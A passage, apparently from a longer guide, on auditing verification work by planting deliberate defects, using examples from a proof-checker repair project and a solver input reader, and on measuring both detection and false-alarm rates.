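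After repairs, the checks stopped all 61. Philipp points out that they might not stop the next variant, and one repair had already failed this way. It was supposed to stop anyone from changing the message a checker prints when it accepts a proof, but an outside reviewer found two new ways to change it. The organiser should therefore use new defects each time and ask several people to invent them, including some who have never seen the audit procedure.

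Small defects are especially worth planting. In the same project, a reviewer made 18 deliberate changes to a program that reads questions for a solver, and the original tests missed 15 of them. One of the 15 swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", much like the change that let the water tank fill to the brim.

The test should also resemble ordinary work. Auditors who know that one entry in ten is bad will read more carefully than those who expect one in a thousand, so the organiser should spread the planted entries thinly and not announce when the test takes place. The organiser also has to count false alarms, meaning legitimate entries that the team rejects, because a team that rejects everything would find all 60 planted entries. The detection rate and the false alarm rate provide real numbers for the earlier calculation of how many alarms to believe.
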